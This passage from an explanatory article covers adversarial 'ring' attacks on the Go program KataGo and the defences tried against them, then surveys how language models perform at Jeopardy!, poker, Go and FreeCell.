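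Elo ratings can't describe this situation because the formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Winning 97.3% of games implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and KataGo is rated far above professionals, who are far above a 17 kyu player.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another free program, Leela Zero, when each was set to 100,000 visits per move.

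Other players have used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists the Chinese program Golaxy. Without retraining, the attacking program did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's success is therefore better evidence than the program's results that the weakness is general.

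### Defences and new attackers

Beginning in December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacking program won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacking program against the improved KataGo. This took about half as much computing power as the original training and raised the attacking program's win rate at 4,096 visits to 47%. The new attack still used a ring, but on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

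Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's, which had continued for another year. They trained one attacking program that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo with a ring. They trained another that used a new trick, leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from capturing back. The second program won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

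Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attack won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the two-stone trick won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacking program, which formed a larger, longer ring and won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacking program against each other, for nine rounds. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attack, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last attacking program, which KataGo hadn't trained against, still beat it in more than half of games at 4,096 visits.

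The table shows how new attacking programs did against versions of KataGo that had trained on earlier attacks.

| Defended version | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

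Each row has a different attacking program, so the rising numbers don't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. The nine rounds made some attacks harder. Two other attacking programs, trained from earlier starting points, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 4% or 5% at 4,096.

Over the nine rounds, training the attacking programs took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. A defender has to do both, because it must find the attacks in order to train against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

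The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This might avoid the weakness if it was caused by starting from small local patterns. The researchers trained the transformer from scratch through self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. A new attacking program still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one position with a ring, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning although Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 2%.

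Combining convolutional and transformer layers may work better than using either design alone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such a network on 24 games from the original attack, and the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But these were fairly small networks trained on human games, and resisting an old attack is easier than resisting a retrained one. KataGo could resist the original attack in 2023, but shortly afterwards it lost to the retrained attacking program.

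The win rates from 2024 may be out of date because KataGo has kept changing, and a major release in 2026 added support for transformers. But the earlier transformer's results suggest that switching to a transformer won't remove the weakness by itself.

### Average strength and the worst case

These attacks arguably do little to weaken the claim that Go programs are superhuman. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, when the world's top player was rated 3,845. With that gap, KataGo would be expected to score about 98% against that player. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading professional, needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo 2–1, apparently without using a ring. Players who want a strong opponent or a second opinion on a move can still rely on KataGo nearly all the time.

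The opposing view is that a program's average results are a poor guide to its worst ones. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails if an observer who knows everything about a game could hand some of the program's moves to a reasonably skilled person, and that person would consistently turn losses into wins without hindsight. All the programs they tested failed, because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring.

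Until someone retrains it, KataGo keeps losing huge groups to a trap that beginners can see. A human champion would watch for the trap after one such loss. Holding programs to this standard could still be unfair, since champions may have weaknesses that would show up if someone could play a million training games against a frozen copy of them. But Pelrine needed no access to the network of the program on KGS, only an idea learned from earlier games.

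Judging by its results against people who play normally, KataGo meets the strict definition of "superhuman", but the 2022 version did not meet it against people who knew about the ring attack, even though they played by the usual rules.

The professionals who lost 60 games in a row to AlphaGo Master didn't know the attack, so their losses don't show that Master could resist it. ELF OpenGo, which used AlphaGo Zero's method, could not resist it. Wang and colleagues report that another team trained an attacking program against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits per move. They estimate that AlphaZero's strength at that setting was somewhere between that of a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman.

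In heads-up limit poker, by contrast, Bowling's team calculated that even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from Cepheus. That limit applies to every strategy, including those nobody has thought of. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, far too many for such a calculation. A successful attack shows that a Go program is at least that exploitable, but a failed one proves very little because a better attack may exist.

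The training methods also differ. Counterfactual regret minimization provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player poker. Idealized forms of self-play have similar proofs, but KataGo's training evidently didn't get close enough to equilibrium to rule out elementary blunders. Heads-up no-limit poker is an intermediate case, because Libratus used regret minimization but nobody could calculate its worst-case performance. The evidence that it was superhuman therefore also comes from its results against the people it played.

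## Language models at the four games, 2020 to 2026

All the programs so far were built for one game or, like Watson, tuned for one over years, whereas a language model isn't built for any of the four. It is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and work through problems step by step. To test one at poker, researchers describe the cards and betting in words and ask for a move.

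A language model's training text includes poker books, Go records and old quiz clues, so the model has some prior exposure to those games. Interpreting its results also requires knowing how much help it had. A model may choose moves by its own reasoning, get each move from a specialised program, or write a program that plays in its place. Success with a solver doesn't show that the model could play well without one.

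### Jeopardy! clues that a model may have seen

Fans of Jeopardy! have put hundreds of thousands of past clues and their answers online. Language models learn largely from web text, so a model may have memorized the answer to an old clue, which wouldn't help it with a new one.

IBM avoided this problem in Watson's practice games by using clues from episodes that hadn't aired. Similarly, a language model could be tested using only clues written after its training text was collected. Comparing its accuracy on those clues and on older ones would give some idea of how much it had memorised, if the two sets were equally hard. Watson did worse on clues written after 2002 just because their style had changed.

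Accuracy alone would still be hard to compare with Watson's 85% precision in 2010, which was for the 70% of clues it was most confident about. A language model that gets 80% of all clues right could have a precision of 80% to 100% on the 70% it is most confident about, depending on how good its confidence estimates are.

On Jeopardy!, a language model would also have to be ready to buzz by the time the host finishes reading a clue, which takes about three seconds. When Provost and colleagues tested language models at poker in March 2026, GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting took more than seven minutes per hand, while the much older GPT-4 took about nine seconds. A poker hand involves several decisions, so a fast model might keep up on Jeopardy!, but only without most of its step-by-step reasoning.

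Current models can very probably answer more clues correctly than Watson could. IBM estimated that the show's ten best players try to answer 85.5% of clues and get 91.5% of those right. Models would have to beat those figures to be better than the best people at question answering. A fair test would need new clues and a time limit.

### Playing poker without help

Poker is easier to test because the cards are new every time. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play heads-up limit hold'em and Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker with a six-card deck. The models ranged from small free ones to OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025. In each game, the models played four specialised programs, including one based on regret minimization. Each pairing lasted 100 hands, made up of 50 deals and the same 50 with the seats swapped.

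All eight models lost to the regret-based program in both games, and these 16 losses together are much more convincing than any single one. In limit hold'em, o4-mini lost 117 chips to the program, or 585 mbb/g, but that number is very uncertain because it comes from so few hands. o4-mini also won 111 chips from one of the other programs and lost 105 to another.

Dai and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote before each move, and found that the models relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the game wrong, and sometimes didn't act on their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly concluded that a ten and a three were a weak hand and that it should fold, but then raised. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak, although that hand wins about 60% of the time.

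The better models' actions mostly matched their reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rated samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2, and both o4-mini and Qwen2.5-3B scored lower for getting the facts right than for acting on their reasoning. In the two games, o4-mini scored 1.56 and 1.65 for facts, and 1.85 and 1.88 for acting on its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored no more than 0.3 for facts and at least 1.5 for acting on its reasoning.

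Provost and colleagues tested newer models over far more hands. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit against the specialised program GTO Wizard AI, and the researchers used AIVAT to remove much of the effect of luck from the results. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/g, about twice as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released two years and nine months later, lost 160 mbb/g.

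Some of the remaining errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread its cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 described its cards as a king and a queen that had made nothing, when it held a seven and a four and had made three fours.

The models were also predictable. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and its opponent raised, it reraised only with its very best hands, so a watchful opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI couldn't exploit this because it doesn't adapt to its opponents. A good professional could adapt, and might win more from GPT-5.3 than GTO Wizard AI did.

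Playing 5,000 hands this way with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, about 13 times what it would have cost to compute the blueprint for Pluribus.

### Expert rules and solvers

In May 2026, *PokerSkill* described a way to improve these results without further training. Ordinary software reads the cards and the betting, so the model can't misread them. The software sorts the hand into one of 23 classes and the betting into one of about 60 patterns, then gives the model only the advice experienced players have written for that situation.

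The software also limits which moves the model can choose. Each hand gets one budget for betting and another for calling, and every bet uses some of it up:

remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of the bets so far

Bigger bets have larger weights. Suppose a middling pair starts with a calling budget of 1.5, and the opponent makes two bets with a weight of 1 each. The first bet reduces the budget to 0.5 and the second to −0.5, at which point the software would no longer treat the hand as strong enough to keep calling. This stops the model from making a series of calls that each look reasonable but together cost too much.

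The table combines these results with those of Provost and colleagues. All are against GTO Wizard AI.

| Player | Help | Result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Expert rules | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Expert rules | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert rules | −87 ± 64 |
| Expert rules with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | −132 ± 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | None | −160 ± 30 |
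| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | −170 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | −178 ± 37 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 champion program | – | −194 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | −308 ± 45 |
| Folding every hand | – | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | None | −1,362 ± 256 |

The margins are only a rough guide. *PokerSkill* treats them as standard errors, while Provost and colleagues call them standard deviations. The two papers also give different margins (44 and 86) for the same result by Claude Opus 4.6.

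GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 132 mbb/g alone but only 57 together. The improvement over either one alone is more than two standard errors, so the combination is probably better than its parts. It is less clear how much the model contributed, because when the rules played alone, the software always took the first move on its list of allowed moves, and a slightly better way of choosing might have improved the result. For Claude Opus 4.7, the improvement is only a little over one standard error.

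*PokerSkill* calls this play competitive with solver-based programs, which is true of Slumbot but not of GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost much less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, although GPT-5.5 and Slumbot never played each other. The system doesn't run a solver during play, but its rules contain much that people have learned from solvers, including tables of how often to play each starting hand.

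No people took part in these tests, so they allow only an indirect comparison with professionals. Libratus beat four top specialists by 147 mbb/g in 2017. GPT-5.5, with no help, lost by 132 mbb/g to a program that is probably at least as strong as Libratus. By this very rough measure, GPT-5.5 lost about as much through its mistakes as the specialists did through theirs. But that doesn't mean it would have played evenly against them. The specialists could have looked for patterns in its play, which neither program did in the same way, and professionals have had years to study with solvers since 2017.

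Dai and colleagues trained a model to use a solver. Their system, ToolPoker, sends the situation to the solver, which returns a recommended move, the chance of winning and the likely hands. ToolPoker cut the small model Qwen2.5-7B's loss to the regret-based program from 68.5 chips to 3 in Leduc hold'em, and from 101 to 5 in limit hold'em. Since the solver picks the moves, this mainly shows that the model can operate it reliably. When they trained the same model to play without a solver, it still lost 34 chips in Leduc hold'em.

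A language model can also write a program to play poker in its place. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had several models write such programs and entered the programs in a six-player tournament, where Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The programs played only one another, so the result doesn't show how they would do against a program like Pluribus.

### Poker between language models

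Language models have also played poker against one another on Kaggle's Game Arena platform. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues reported on ten models from early that year. Each pair played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit, for 900,000 hands across all pairs. The models played each series of 100 hands twice with the cards swapped, as in the matches against Polaris. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, and its 95% confidence interval didn't overlap with those of the other models.

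To let models adapt, the rules allowed them to see the full record of earlier hands during each series. This included the opponent's cards in hands that ended with a fold, which players normally never see. Models were instructed to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

So many hands were necessary because luck is a much bigger factor in no-limit than in limit. DeepStack's results before the adjustment for luck imply that a single hand has a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, or 24,000 mbb. The standard error after 3,800 hands is then

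24,000 / √3,800 ≈ 390 mbb/g

In PokerBattle, a five-day contest among nine models, each model played about 3,800 hands. OpenAI's o3 won, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. The win is weak evidence that o3 was the best of the nine and no evidence that it was good at poker. In *chatgpt is shockingly bad at poker*, Nate Silver asked o3 to simulate a hand for eight players and found that it got nearly everything wrong.

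A short contest can still be informative if one player wins by a large enough margin. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished $15,730 ahead. The standard deviation of its result per tournament was $715, so the standard error of its total was 715 × √50, or about $5,060, and its profit was about three times that. GPT-5.4, which had done about as well as Opus 4.6 against GTO Wizard AI, lost a little.

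In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a full-ring contest, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 got the highest rating. Such contests only rank the models against one another, so the best of them could still be much worse than a professional.

The company dev.fun (2026), which runs contests for AI programs, announced that the best entries in its $50,000 tournament would play the poker professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates in June 2026. Entrants could give their programs solvers, so a win wouldn't necessarily show that a language model can beat professionals by itself.

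### Go

Language models have been much worse at Go. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave models the list of moves from each of 1,000 unfinished games and asked for the next move. An answer counted as correct if it was one of up to ten moves KataGo had suggested. The best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 34.3%. A small Go network trained to imitate beginners scored 67.4%.

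The researchers then trained a language model for Go. They used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions and turned the results into written explanations with a fixed template. They mixed these with Go commentary and examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. The model then practised choosing moves by itself. It earned up to 1 point for KataGo's top-ranked move, up to 0.8 for the second or third, up to 0.6 for the rest of the top ten and 0.1 for anything else, as long as the answer was in the right format. It also earned more for accurately estimating its chance of winning.

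The resulting model, LoGos, scored 88.6% and could still solve general problems. It learned from millions of positions that KataGo had analysed, so it is partly a specialised Go program, though it works in words and doesn't run a search or use KataGo during a game.

Ma and colleagues rate LoGos at about the level of human professionals. Their test of single moves is poor evidence for this, because a beginner scores only about 21 percentage points lower than LoGos, and a player who finds reasonable moves 90% of the time can still lose games through the other 10%. Their better evidence comes from full games against networks that imitate strong players and against a version of Golaxy that plays like a mid-level professional. LoGos didn't play any professionals, and these results don't show that it is close to KataGo in strength.

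LoGos's explanations are less reliable than its moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a further-trained version of the model on Go terms such as "atari". A stone or group is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move. When the model labelled a move as atari, it tended to favour that move, even in positions where the reference evaluation rated another move higher.

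Language models have also helped design Go programs, though not very strong ones so far. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used them to develop methods that work for several different games. One of the resulting programs, which combined search with reinforcement learning, won at most 0.2% of its games against KataGo on a 9-by-9 board and at most about 2% on a 13-by-13 board. Giving it 16 times as much search didn't help. A program meant for many games was unlikely to beat one developed for Go over several years.

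The scores for general models may already be out of date. At poker, the best unaided result against GTO Wizard AI improved from a loss of 1,362 mbb/g with GPT-4 to a loss of 132 mbb/g with GPT-5.5 in about three years, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released closer to the middle of that period than the end. Newer models could also be much better at Go, but they would have to improve enormously to challenge KataGo.

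### FreeCell

Whether a model can use a program matters even more at FreeCell. A model that can run code could download Freecell Solver, which needs about six milliseconds per deal, or probably write a decent solver itself. It would then win nearly every winnable deal, but the comparison would be between people and the solver.

To solve a FreeCell deal without a solver, a language model has to keep track of 52 cards through a long series of moves. The shortest solutions to the Microsoft deals average 77 moves. If a model writes out a whole 77-move solution at once and has a 1% chance of losing track at each move, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^77, or about 46%. Showing it the new position after every move would remove most of this difficulty, although it would still have to avoid moves that make the deal impossible much later. A test should therefore specify whether the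 model sees each new position. New random deals would also be better than the Microsoft ones, since people have published solutions to those.

An unaided language model would have to lose no more than about one FreeCell deal in 20,000 to match the human record of 20,000 wins in a row, and it would probably take far longer than a solver on each deal.
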